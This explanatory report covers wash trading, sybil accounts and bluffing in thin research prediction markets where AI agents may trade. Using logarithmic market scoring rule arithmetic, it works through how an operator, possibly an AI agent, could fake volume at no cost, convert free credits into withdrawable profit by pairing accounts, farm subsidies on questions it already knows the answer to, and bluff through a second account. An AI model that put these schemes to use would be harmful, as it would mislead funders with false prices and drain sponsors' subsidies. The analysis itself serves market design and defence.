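# Wash trading and sybil accounts in thin research markets run by AI agents

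## Research markets, market makers and fake traders

Wash trading is trading with oneself to make a market look busier than it is. Sybil accounts appear to belong to separate traders but have one operator, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent. Both are known on financial exchanges and online platforms, and they also threaten research markets, which are prediction markets on scientific claims. A research market often has few traders on each question, and funders or laboratories may use its prices to rate or reward research. Researchers have begun to build research markets in which some or all of the traders are programs, which an operator can copy with almost no effort.

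### What a research market trades

Suppose a psychology paper reports that people solve more anagrams after a ten-minute walk, and a second laboratory plans to repeat the experiment on a larger sample. In the usual arrangement, a sponsor opens a market on whether the finding will replicate and writes down in advance what will count as a replication. Traders can buy a yes share, which pays one credit if the finding replicates and nothing otherwise, or a no share, which pays one credit if it doesn't replicate and nothing otherwise. Once the second laboratory has its result, the sponsor settles the market and pays the holders of the winning shares.

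If "yes" shares trade at 0.60, a trader who puts the chance of replication at 75% expects to gain 0.15 credits per share and has a reason to buy. A trader who puts it at 40% has a reason to sell, or to buy "no" shares. The price settles when nobody with money left disagrees with it enough to trade, and observers read that price as the crowd's probability. This reading is approximate, because a trader with a large budget moves the price further than an equally well-informed trader with a small one, and cautious traders stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate. *Predicting replicability*, an analysis of four forecasting projects, accepts the interpretation only "with some caveats".

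In those four projects, researchers received tokens and traded contracts on published findings for ten days or two weeks, before the replication results were public. The organisers converted their earnings into money at the end. Other markets have taken their questions from programmes run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covers a DARPA social science programme in which each participant received $50 to trade with, and a contract paid out only if the data supported a hypothesis with a Bayes factor (a measure of the strength of evidence) of at least 10. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes a one-week market in 2019 on the share of findings that would replicate in each discipline and period.

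The sponsor of a research market expects to lose money because it offers traders a subsidy in return for what they know. Replications are slow and expensive, and a decent forecast helps the sponsor decide which ones to run.

### The thin-market problem

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A buyer needs someone on the list who is willing to sell at an acceptable price, and the list may well be empty for the anagram question. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that traders have to agree on both what to trade and when. An offer that sits on the book for days is risky for the person who made it, because someone with fresher news will accept it when it has become a bad deal. In the paper's extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. Nobody will take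 the other side of that person's bet, so the information never reaches the price. Even two informed traders may refuse to deal, because each can take the other's eagerness to bet as a sign that the bet is a bad one.

Research markets with human traders attract some activity, but little on each question. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports 162 active traders and 4,412 transactions over two weeks. The average question drew 65 traders and about 108 transactions, or fewer than eight transactions a day and fewer than two per trader.

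An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade with the sponsor's money, so traders do not need to find a willing counterparty. Hanson's version grew out of scoring rules, which are formulas that pay a single forecaster according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. Under his market scoring rule, anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one if they agree to pay the previous forecaster under the same formula. The sponsor pays only the last forecaster. The same rule can therefore pay a lone forecaster or run a market with many participants.

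A market maker is also useful when the traders are AI agents. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, points out that a language model has no persistent memory and cannot wait for an order to fill. An automated market maker suits these traders because it responds to every order immediately, during the same call in which the model places it.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

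The usual choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which set the prices in the four replication projects and in the DARPA social science markets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, is the main reference for it. For a yes/no question, let y and n be the numbers of yes and no shares that the market maker has sold. Its cost function is

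C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and a trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. If the difference is negative, the trader receives money. The price of a very small quantity of yes shares is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and the price of no shares is 1 − p. Only the starting and finishing totals matter to the bill, whatever the route between them, which is why a purchase and its exact reversal cancel out if there are no fees and nobody trades in between.

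The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. In the anagram market, with b = 100 and no shares sold, the price starts at 0.50. A trader who buys 50 yes shares raises C from 69.3 to 97.4, pays 28.1 credits (about 0.56 a share) and moves the price to 0.62. To move the price from 0.50 to 0.70, the trader must buy 84.7 shares for 51.1 credits. The trader makes a profit of 33.6 credits if the finding replicates and loses all 51.1 if it fails. Someone who believes the chance of replication is 70% expects to gain 8.2 credits on average from this trade, and would expect less from buying fewer or more shares, which makes the rule useful for collecting honest opinions.

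The sponsor's loss is capped. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives the loss as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price for the outcome that occurs. A closing price cannot exceed 1, so a sponsor who opens a two-outcome market at even prices can lose at most b ln 2, or 69.3 credits at b = 100. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the general bound as b ln N for a question with N possible outcomes.

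That figure depends on the market opening at even odds. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate to minimise their expected cost. A sponsor who opens the anagram market at 0.20, and is right about the odds, will pay at most 50 credits on average, but can pay up to 160.9 if the finding replicates.

Because b also sets how much money it takes to move the price, a sponsor who lowers b to reduce the subsidy makes the price cheaper to push. The sponsor has a reason to lower it, since thirty questions at b = 100 carry a maximum loss of 2,079 credits. At b = 10, the maximum loss per question from an even start is 6.9 credits and the cost of lifting the price from 0.50 to 0.70 is 5.1, both a tenth of their values at b = 100.

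A thin market is one with so few traders or trades that a single participant can move its price. Under the LMSR, thinness depends on how large a trader's budget is relative to b and how soon someone else will trade the price back. The markets in Galanis's experiments were very thin. Three language-model agents, each with £1,000, took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds under an LMSR equivalent to b = 100. By the formulas above, any one of them could have moved the price from 0.50 to above 0.9999 by spending its starting money. The questions concerned a fictional company's profits, so the experiments show how AI agents trade under this rule but not how well they judge research.

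### A replication market with AI traders

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes the markets closest to this report's subject, in which programs and scientists traded alongside each other on real replication studies. The markets ran in April 2023 and covered thirty studies, five from each of six fields, whose replication results were still unpublished. The studies came from SCORE, a DARPA programme on the credibility of research.

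The artificial traders are much simpler than a language model. The team began with 402 earlier replication studies whose outcomes it knew, and reduced each paper to 41 numerical features covering such things as statistical evidence, authors, journal and funding. Each agent starts at one paper's position in the feature space and specialises in the contract that matches that paper's outcome, "will replicate" or "will not replicate". It bids when a new paper falls inside a region around that position, roughly an ellipsoid, and its buying also depends on the market price. A genetic algorithm trains the agents through repeated selection, in which those that make money on known cases stay in the market, reproduce and mutate. The team also rejected settings that made the regions so small that no agent traded, or so large that every agent did.

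In the live markets, each agent had $500, enough to keep it solvent for the full 12 hours, while each human had $25 per market. Everyone traded one share at a time, and the LMSR updated the price after every transaction. Every second, the platform processed the agents' orders, then the humans' in order of arrival. Humans could buy and sell, but agents could only buy. The human traders were doctoral students, faculty and other PhD holders from the relevant fields. They had the full papers two days ahead and could judge a design or an argument in ways that 41 features cannot capture. In a survey afterwards, most said they had relied on their prior beliefs about whether the claim would replicate.

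The team held a separate event for each field, with 31 to 40 participants, not all of whom traded in every market. The paper does not give the number of trades per market. It reports accuracy as mean absolute error, the average distance between the final price and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it did not). The team also ran markets without agents in three of the fields.

| Field | Agents and humans | Agents only | Humans only |
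|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.386 | 0.480 | not run |
| Economics | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| Education | 0.488 | 0.458 | not run |
| Marketing | 0.490 | 0.430 | not run |
| Psychology | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.378 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets generally matched or beat the agents alone, and on this measure they did so in four of six fields. Accuracy was modest, however, since a market that priced every question at 0.50 would score exactly 0.500. The agents alone priced all thirty studies between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted replication every time and were right about the 17 that replicated. The mixed markets were right about 16. Results from agents bred in this way are little evidence of how well a current language model could forecast, but the experiment shows that a research market with AI traders can run.

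The agents had no reason to cheat because one team built and ran all of them, selection rewarded profit on settled questions, and no agent had an outside owner with a stake in the price. An open market with agents from many operators would lack those protections.

### Wash trades, sybil accounts and what an operator gains

The standard definition of a wash trade comes from the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. It describes transactions entered into "to give the appearance that purchases and sales have been made" but "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". In the anagram market, an operator could buy 50 yes shares and sell them straight back, or have one of its accounts buy while another sells. Either way, the market records trades but the operator's total holdings stay the same.

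In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur introduced the term "sybil" for the forging of multiple identities in computer networks that rely on several independent machines to check one another. He distinguished entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names under which they appear to others. If one entity holds many identities, a system that consults five of them may be consulting the same participant five times. A market price has the same weakness when people treat it as the view of many traders. An operator can wash trade without sybil accounts, or use them for other purposes, such as collecting several sign-up bonuses.

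An operator with an agent in a research market could use these methods to get more volume, apparent agreement or subsidy money.

Traders have a reason to fake volume wherever a platform rewards activity. Chakravorti and colleagues required at least three trades before a human could collect any winnings. This is a sensible rule against idle participants, but a trader with no opinion could satisfy it by buying a share and selling it back twice, which makes four trades. A platform that ranked agents by trades, or promoted its busiest questions, would create the same incentive on a larger scale. In *How a Prediction Dies*, Lei and Lei (2026) describe a loosely comparable case on AITRAP, a platform where language-model agents earn rewards for adding entries to a public ledger and stake value on claims. After the platform changed its rewards in October 2026, activity rose markedly, with single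 agents adding tens of entries an hour. Lei and Lei, one of whom belongs to the AITRAP project, hypothesize that the new incentives explain why the pattern they were tracking broke down. AITRAP is not a prediction market, and they report no wash trading.

An agent can gain from the appearance of agreement when market prices decide which research is done next. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) envisage AI critics that stake computing credits on untested hypotheses, with the resulting prices steering laboratories towards the most promising ones. The agent that proposed a hypothesis would receive royalties if the hypothesis passed the test. That agent benefits from a high price before anyone knows whether the hypothesis is true, because a hypothesis with a low price may never get laboratory time. Tomašev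 and colleagues warn that swarms of coordinated agents could inflate the priority of ideas in this way. Real traders might add to the effect, since some of the scientists in the 2023 markets reported looking at price trends before buying.

The most obvious motive for opening fake accounts is to collect subsidies. The DARPA social science market gave every participant $50, and Galanis gave every agent £1,000. If each new account comes with an endowment, a trader who opens ten accounts collects ten endowments. Chakravorti and colleagues had some protection because they recruited researchers through addresses on university websites. An open market for software agents has no such filter unless its sponsor builds one.

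There is no documented case of an operator doing any of this in an AI-run research market. The direct evidence comes from markets with human traders and from crypto prediction markets such as Polymarket, where researchers have measured wash trading in the transaction records. The costs and gains in a research market can be calculated from the LMSR formulas, but how often AI agents or their owners would do this is conjecture.

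## What trading with oneself costs in a logarithmic market maker

Suppose an operator wants the anagram market to look busy. The market maker uses b = 100, a yes share is priced at 0.50 and the platform charges no fee. The operator buys 138.6 yes shares for 91.6 credits, which raises the price to 0.80. It then sells them all back for 91.6 credits, which returns the price to 0.50. The platform has recorded 277.3 shares of volume, or 183.3 credits. The operator can repeat this a hundred times with the same 91.6 credits and produce about 27,700 shares of volume.

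### Why the round trip is free

A trader's profit on a single trade follows the same formula as the sponsor's loss, with the prices before and after the trade replacing the opening and closing prices. If the finding replicates, the purchase earns 100 ln(0.8/0.5), or 47.0 credits, and the sale loses the same amount. If it doesn't, the purchase loses 91.6 credits and the sale recovers them. Hanson shows that the intermediate terms cancel in this way over any sequence of forecasts. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) proves that a trader makes the same profit whether the market maker pays for forecasts or sells shares, so the cancellation also holds for share trading.

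Economists call this property path independence. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010), in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, define it as the requirement that every closed loop of trades balances to zero, and they count it as a virtue. The market maker needs to track only how many shares are outstanding, traders gain nothing by splitting an order into pieces, and no one can build a "money pump", a series of trades that makes a profit without risk. But because a closed loop also loses nothing, a trader can use one to generate volume for free.

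The operator can manage with fewer than 91.6 credits. At a price of 0.50, a single yes share costs just over half a credit and moves the price by a quarter of a percentage point. Buying and reselling one share 139 times produces 278 shares of volume and leaves the price chart almost flat.

Trading with oneself is harder to repeat in a market that forbids selling, as the 2023 replication markets did for their artificial agents. After buying 138.6 yes shares, the operator can still return the price to 0.50 by buying 138.6 no shares for 47.0 credits. It has then spent a total of 138.6 credits on a bundle that pays 138.6 credits whatever the outcome. The volume is still free, but the credits are tied up until the market resolves, so the operator can use each credit only once, to buy two shares.

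### One account is enough

An operator who wants to trade with itself on an order book has to place both a buy order and a sell order at a matching price, usually from two accounts, and a stranger may take one of them first. It can instead buy from strangers and sell back to strangers, but then it loses the spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, on every share. The LMSR has no spread for very small trades, and when the operator reverses a larger trade, it goes back through the same prices.

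An exchange with an order book can ban trades between accounts with the same owner, because that owner is on both sides of every such trade. With an automated market maker, the owner trades against the market maker, as in any honest purchase. One account can therefore wash trade alone, and a ban on trading between one's own accounts doesn't stop it. A rule against buying and reselling without a lasting change of position would prohibit this and would be closer to the CFTC's definition of a wash trade, but it would also catch honest traders who change their minds.

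### When somebody trades in between

The round trip is free only if nobody else trades between its two legs. Suppose the operator has pushed the price to 0.80, and a second trader, who thinks 0.50 was right, returns it to 0.50 by buying 138.6 no shares for 47.0 credits. If the operator now sells its yes shares, it receives only 47.0 credits and pushes the price down to 0.20, for a loss of 44.6 credits. The second trader can then sell the no shares for 91.6 credits, making a profit of 44.6. This equals the operator's loss because the market maker is back where it began.

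If the operator instead keeps its shares and the true probability is 0.50, they are worth 69.3 credits on average, so its expected loss is 22.3 credits. But if another trader follows the price upwards, moving it from 0.80 to 0.90 before the operator sells, the operator makes a profit of 20.8 credits.

Small, fast trades remove most of this risk. An operator holding one share loses about a tenth of a credit if the price drops from 0.50 to 0.40 before it can sell. If a platform accepts orders at any time, a program can send both orders almost together, and in a market with eight transactions a day, another trader will rarely trade between them. Turn-taking, as in Galanis's experiments, makes wash trading less convenient. If each turn allows one order, an agent must wait for the other two agents to act before it can reverse its own purchase.

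### Fees against rewards

A 1% fee on the value of each trade makes the large round trip cost 1.83 credits, half on each leg. The round trip costs 5.50 credits at 3%, the rate Othman and colleagues use to illustrate how an LMSR market could turn a profit.

If the platform also pays traders for volume, as some crypto exchanges do, wash trading can be profitable. Let r be the reward and f the fee, both as a share of the value traded. An operator who wash trades a value of V gains (r − f)V, which is positive whenever r exceeds f. With a reward of 1.5% and a fee of 1%, each large round trip earns 0.92 credits and a thousand of them earn 916. The LMSR's cap on the sponsor's loss, 69.3 credits in this market, does not limit this profit because it covers only the market maker's dealings in shares.

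The reward and the fee can be compared this way only if both are calculated on the same base. Suppose a platform charges 1% of trade value but pays a reward of 0.002 credits per share traded. At a price of 0.50, the fee is 0.005 credits per share and wash trading loses money. At 0.10, the fee is 0.001 credits and wash trading makes a profit. An operator would therefore look for questions where one side is cheap and trade that side.

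A fixed prize pool limits the sponsor's losses, but an operator can easily capture much of the pool in a thin market. Suppose traders share 100 credits in proportion to the value they trade, and the fee is 1%. If honest traders trade 2,000 credits, the operator maximizes its profit by washing about 2,470 more, which nets 30.6 credits after fees. If honest traders trade only 200, the operator washes about 1,210 and nets 73.7.

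### The cost of a false price

A completed round trip returns the price to where it started. To make a price change last, the operator has to keep its shares, which exposes it to the outcome.

Suppose the price starts at the true probability p and the operator moves it to q. It gains b ln(q/p) if the finding replicates and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, obtain a trader's expected payoff by weighting the gain under each outcome by its probability. Doing that here and reversing the sign gives

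expected cost = b [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the operator has an even chance of losing 91.6 credits or gaining 47.0, so the expected loss is 22.3 credits.

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, which measures how inaccurate the forecast q is when the true probabilities are p. It is the logarithm of the ratio of true to quoted probability, averaged over the outcomes using the true probabilities. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) notes that the divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two forecasts agree, and is not symmetric. For example, moving the quote from a true 0.50 to 0.80 costs 22.3 credits, while moving it from a true 0.80 to 0.50 costs 19.3.

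The table gives the cost of several false prices when the true probability is 0.50 and b = 100. The payment is also the most the operator can lose.

| False price | Yes shares | Payment (credits) | Expected cost (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20.1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 51.1 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | 391.2 | 161.4 |

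Small distortions cost very little because the cost initially grows roughly with the square of the distortion's size. At b = 10, holding the price at 0.80 would cost an expected 2.2 credits.

If the market doesn't start at the true probability p, the formula gives the profit the operator forgoes by not stopping at p. When the true chance is 70% and the price starts at 0.50, an operator who overshoots to 0.80 still expects to gain 5.4 credits, which is 2.8 less than the 8.2 expected by an honest trader who stops at 0.70. An operator with good information can therefore exaggerate somewhat and still expect a profit.

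The expected loss from a false price is someone else's expected gain. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) equates a trader's expected profit under the LMSR with the same divergence, so a trader who knows the truth and moves the price from 0.80 back to 0.50 expects to earn 22.3 credits. If nobody corrects the price before resolution, the sponsor keeps the money.

The operator bears this cost only if it still holds the shares at resolution, or if someone trades against it first. If it sells them back before resolution and nobody else has traded, it recovers the full 91.6 credits. A funder who looked at the market before the sale would have seen a price of 0.80, so the cost depends heavily on how long a false price can last.

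### Market makers that deepen with trading

Under the LMSR, the sponsor has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade, and a given bet moves the price as much after heavy trading as at the start. Othman and colleagues replace the fixed b with a constant, α, times the total number of outstanding shares, so the market deepens as traders accumulate positions. They prove that no market maker can combine this growing depth with path independence and prices that always add up to 1. They give up the last property, so the yes and no prices add up to slightly more than 1, and the excess works like a commission.

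Because their rule keeps path independence, buying shares and selling them back still costs nothing. With α = 0.05, a value they use in their illustrations, and 1,000 shares of each kind outstanding, b is 100. Buying 138.6 yes shares costs 95.2 credits and raises b to 106.9. Selling them returns the 95.2 credits and brings b back to 100. This kind of wash trading adds recorded volume but no lasting depth, since b depends on outstanding shares and the round trip adds none.

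Li and Vaughan (2013), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, see a drawback in relying on the number of outstanding shares when traders can sell, because a low total may mean either that hardly anyone has traded or that many people have traded and their purchases and sales have cancelled out. They therefore allow only purchases, so a trader who wants to exit a "yes" position must buy "no" shares. This also prevents traders from selling one share of each kind for more than the 1 credit the pair will pay.

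Washing now costs money and changes the depth. In the example with α = 0.05, an operator who buys 138.6 shares of each kind pays 148.2 credits for a guaranteed payout of 138.6. The operator loses 9.6 credits and raises b from 100 to 113.9. This loss is ln 2, or 0.69 credits, per unit of b, the same amount a sponsor would have to put at risk to add that depth under the ordinary LMSR. An operator might pay this to make a false price harder for a trader with a small budget to correct. However, the extra depth pulls the price towards even odds, so the operator would have to buy more yes shares to hold it at 0.80.

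Othman and colleagues also consider keeping the LMSR and spending part of a fee on raising b. With a 3% fee, of which 2% goes into depth, the large round trip costs about 5.5 credits and raises b from 100 to roughly 105. They fault the scheme because each increase in b pulls prices towards even odds and because the result depends on how traders split their orders.

Other designs count volume directly. Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014), in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, add a running total that rises with every purchase or sale. A round trip restores the number of outstanding shares but leaves the running total higher. In the market maker they propose, the higher total permanently deepens the market, and the operator pays for the added depth by charging a spread.

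The spread is designed to shrink towards zero as volume grows. This benefits honest traders, but it also makes a round trip of a given size cheaper as recorded volume rises, including volume the operator has faked. In Li and Vaughan's purchase-only markets, the spread grows instead, which keeps wash trading expensive but also charges honest traders who want to reverse a position. Abernethy and colleagues leave traders' identities out of their framework, so washed volume deepens the market just as honest volume does.

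## Taking subsidies with several accounts

An operator who bets its own money in an LMSR market gains nothing by splitting a trade among several accounts. If one account raises the price in the anagram market from 0.50 to 0.70 and another raises it to 0.80, together they pay 91.6 credits, the same as a single account would, and make the same total profit. Hanson concludes more generally that traders as a group can take from the market maker only what one forecaster could have earned alone.

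Fortnow and Sami call a market rule "myopically sybilproof" if an agent never profits from dividing its budget among identities that trade one after another. The LMSR has this property. The guarantee is only myopic, so it may fail when an operator trades both before and after honest traders.

Extra accounts are therefore profitable only if the platform grants something to each account or each market. Even a cap on stakes does this, because it gives each account its own allowance. If each account can spend at most 25 credits, a trader who knows that the finding will replicate can raise the price from 0.50 to 0.61 and earn 20.0 credits. With four accounts, the same trader can raise it to 0.82 and earn 49.0. The larger gains come from free credit, subsidised questions and limits on how often an account may trade. The calculations for these cases are derived from the LMSR formulas, with b = 100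 and no fees unless stated.

### Moving free credit between accounts

Suppose a platform gives every new account 100 free credits. Traders can bet these credits but can't withdraw them, and they can exchange any profit for money. An operator opens accounts A and B. Account A spends 91.6 of its credits on 138.6 yes shares and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80. Account B then spends 47.0 of its credits on 138.6 no shares and moves the price back to 0.50.

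| Outcome | Account A | Account B | Pair | Operator can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding replicates | +47.0 | −47.0 | 0 | 47.0 |
| It doesn't replicate | −91.6 | +91.6 | 0 | 91.6 |

The operator has taken no view on the anagram study and has put up none of its own money, yet whatever the result, it can withdraw the winning account's profit and abandon the losing account. The market maker breaks even, so the money comes from the endowments. The sponsor pays out the winner's profit but can't recover the matching loss, because the loser was betting credit the sponsor had given it.

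The operator does better with smaller steps. If A buys one yes share, B buys one no share and they repeat this 200 times, the price never moves more than about a quarter of a percentage point from 0.50. Each account spends about 100 credits on 200 shares. Whichever side wins, one account doubles its money, and the operator withdraws about 100 credits. A single account could also gamble its endowment, but its own purchases would raise the price it pays. Spending 100 credits on yes shares would earn it a profit of 49.0 credits if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise, or 24.5 on average at even odds. Using two accounts roughly doubles the average return per account, to 50 credits, and removes the risk.

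This method converts half of the endowments on one question, because every account on the losing side loses all its credit. The winners still have their original free credit, so the operator can pair them again on another question. Each pairing empties one account and produces 100 credits of withdrawable profit, and the operator can repeat the process until one funded account remains.

| Accounts | Free credit issued | Withdrawn after one question | Withdrawn after enough questions |
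|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 99,900 |

The sponsor's loss on the market maker still stays within its limit of 69.3 credits per question. The larger liability is the number of accounts times the endowment, so a budget that covers only the market maker's loss is too small. If an open market gave each newcomer $50, as the DARPA social science market gave its participants, each fake account would be worth about $25 on one question and nearly $50 over several. The scheme would be profitable as long as opening an account cost less than that.

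The operator does best on questions near even odds. At a price of 0.20, it needs four accounts buying "no" shares to balance one account buying "yes" shares. It then withdraws 400 credits if the answer is yes and 100 if the answer is no. If the price matches the true probability, it withdraws an average of 160 credits from five endowments, compared with 250 at even odds.

A minimum number of trades before withdrawal does little to stop this, since both accounts are trading anyway. A fee of 1% on trade value would take about 2 credits from each pair. If the platform let traders withdraw the endowment itself, the operator wouldn't need to trade. If it paid prizes only to the richest accounts, the operator could use a series of opposite bets to gather ten endowments in one account and move it up the rankings. These transfers work in any market where one account can lose what another wins, not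 only in those that use the LMSR.

An operator can also exploit accounts that are allowed to go into debt. The operator places opposite bets from two accounts with borrowed credit, keeps the winning account's profit and never repays the losing account's debt.

### Markets on questions with known answers

Some platforms subsidise trading on questions that users create. An AI agent could run a computational experiment, find that it succeeds, and then open a market on whether it will succeed. If the price starts at 0.50, a second account run by the same operator can buy yes shares and wait for the market to resolve.

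The profit approaches b ln 2, or 69.3 credits, as the price approaches 1. Pushing the price from 0.80 to 0.99 adds only 21.3 credits of profit but ties up about 300 more credits of capital. The operator gets its stake back at resolution, so it can reuse the capital sooner if the question settles quickly. A hundred such questions would yield up to 6,931 credits.

A creator that also chooses the opening price can ask for a larger subsidy. An agent that already knows the answer is yes could open the market at 0.05, and its second account's profit would approach 100 ln(1/0.05), or 299.6 credits. Hanson advises opening a market at the sponsor's best estimate, but this protects the sponsor only if the estimate comes from someone loyal to the sponsor.

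In the market maker's records, these trades look the same as an honest informed trader's. A scientist who had quietly repeated the anagram experiment would also buy yes shares until the price was nearly 1 and collect the same 69.3 credits, and the sponsor would be pleased. The second account doesn't increase the profit. It helps the creator only if the platform bans creators from trading on their own questions, or if a reviewer would suspect a creator who always won.

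The two cases differ in how much the answer is worth to the sponsor. If the sponsor chose the anagram question because it was deciding whether to pay for a replication, 69.3 credits may be a bargain for a reliable answer. But the LMSR pays the same amount for any yes/no question that starts at even odds and ends in certainty. An agent could run a program on a thousand random inputs, then open a market for each input on whether the program will finish within a minute. The prices would end up accurate, but the sponsor would have paid up to 69,315 credits for facts it had no use for. The sponsor also gains little if the agent was about to publish the result anyway.

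The problem is worse when the creator decides how its own question resolves. It then needs no knowledge of the answer, because it can buy yes shares with one account and resolve the question to yes with another. Manifold, a play-money prediction site where users write the questions, generally leaves resolution to the creator. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post by a regular user, notes that moderators can reverse unjustified decisions. The post also describes "personal markets", in which people earned play money by completing tasks they had set for themselves. Anyone betting on their own task controlled the outcome, although the market might still have motivated them to do the task.

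Making creators pay the subsidy removes the basic profit from collecting it with a second account. According to a guide to Manifold on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, creating a market costs 50 units of play money, which become the pool that traders bet against. A creator who wins that pool with a second account only recovers its own money, and it risks losing the pool to an honest trader who gets there first. The protection weakens if the platform adds its own money, for example by rewarding the creator for every new trader.

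### Bluffing through a second account

A sponsor might allow each account only one trade per question to get traders to reveal what they know. The reasoning is sound, since the LMSR rewards honesty from a trader who acts only once, while one who expects to return may prefer to bluff. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) defines bluffing as betting against one's own information so that others make mistakes the bluffer can later exploit. Dimitrov and Sami's *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets* (2008) analysed bluffing earlier, and the 2010 paper combines their results with those of another team.

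An operator with two accounts can evade the limit by bluffing with one and correcting the price with the other. Whether this is worth doing depends on how the operator's private information relates to everyone else's.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, the traders' pieces of information are independent once the true answer is fixed. This would be roughly true if two agents had each run a small pilot of the anagram experiment, since both results would be noisy evidence about the same effect. They show that honest betting is then an equilibrium, so no trader can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Honest betting is the only equilibrium if the market has a fixed number of trades and every possible piece of information points to a different probability. The two pilots partly duplicate each other, so each agent wants to trade first, before the other takes the profit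 from what they both know.

In the other situation, the pieces of information are independent of each other from the start and jointly determine the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that honest betting is not an equilibrium here if at least one trader can trade more than once and every trader's information always matters to the final estimate. Their example is a market on whether two coins have both landed heads. The anagram study would fit the same pattern if it could replicate only when the word list suited the new participants and the walking route was quiet, and if each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met. The correct opening price would then be 0.25.

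Suppose an operator has checked the word list and another trader has checked the route. If both are honest and each trades once, the operator earns an average of 21.6 credits by trading first and 34.7 by trading second. The operator earns more by waiting because each piece of information is worth more when combined with the other. A limit of one trade per account therefore gives even honest traders a reason to wait.

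Suppose the operator finds that the word list is unsuitable, so the study can't replicate. Honest selling would earn it up to 28.8 credits. It can instead pretend that the list is fine by using its first account to raise the price from 0.25 to 0.50, which costs 40.5 credits that it is certain to lose. If the route is noisy, the other trader pushes the price down to nearly zero and the bluff fails. If the route is quiet, the other trader believes both conditions hold and buys yes shares heavily. Suppose that trader runs out of money at a price of 0.90, after spending 160.9 credits. The operator's second account then pushes the price back down and earns up to 230.3 credits. Averaged over both possibilities, the bluff nets 74.6 credits, more than twice what honest selling would earn.

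A trader who expected bluffs wouldn't buy so eagerly. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium in a restricted version of the coin game, where the first trader can either tell the truth or act as if its coin came up heads. Under their formula, a first trader with bad news bluffs one time in three when the coins are fair. The second trader allows for this and raises the price only to 0.75 when its own news is good. The bluffer loses 40.5 credits on its opening bet, then gains 138.6 if the second trader has good news, which happens half the time. Its average profit is 28.8 credits, the same as it would make by telling the truth.

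The operator still benefits from being able to bluff. When its news is good, the other trader's caution leaves the price too low, and the operator can collect the difference with its second account. Over all cases, its average profit rises from 21.6 to 28.8 credits, while the other trader's falls from 34.7 to 27.5. The sponsor pays the same total because the last trade sets the price correctly, but anyone who relied on an earlier price may have seen a deliberately false one.

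A limit of one trade per account could therefore do harm if the platform can't enforce it but honest traders think it does. They would then wrongly assume that every trade is sincere, which makes bluffing most profitable. Free credit adds to the harm because the operator can take the 40.5-credit loss on an account it plans to abandon.

Chen and colleagues propose reducing the gains and losses on later trades by multiplying the payoff of the i-th trade by δ^(i−1), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. A trader who delays or bluffs therefore collects less when it later tells the truth. They prove that in a two-trader market where the pieces of information are independent from the start, the price still converges on the right answer and its expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of trades.

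The proof assumes that the two traders take strict turns. In an open market, an operator with many accounts could use the discount to shrink everyone else's payoffs. At δ = 0.9, 44 tiny trades cut all later payoffs by more than 99%. An operator could raise the price from a correct 0.50 to 0.80, make those trades, and leave the next trader an expected reward of about 0.2 credits for a correction that would normally earn 22.3. Discounting by clock time would prevent this, but it would also underpay anyone who brought new information late in the market.

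It is unclear how often traders bluff in practice. In the University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, Sami says, "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable." That is a judgement about the model, and Dimitrov and Sami describe the empirical results on such strategies as inconclusive. The theory also leaves many research questions unclassified. For example, two agents may share some evidence about an effect while each also knows something separate about the planned replication, and Chen and colleagues don't analyse such mixtures.

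### Bonus abuse on play-money markets

Manifold has offered several of the grants that make extra accounts valuable. According to one version of its FAQ, every user receives 500 mana, the site's play currency, and can convert earnings into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. Another version lists a starting grant of 1,000 mana. If only earnings could be donated, two accounts with 500 mana each could have bet against each other to turn one starting grant into a $5 donation. This would have been worthwhile only if the operator cared about the charity or about its place in the rankings.

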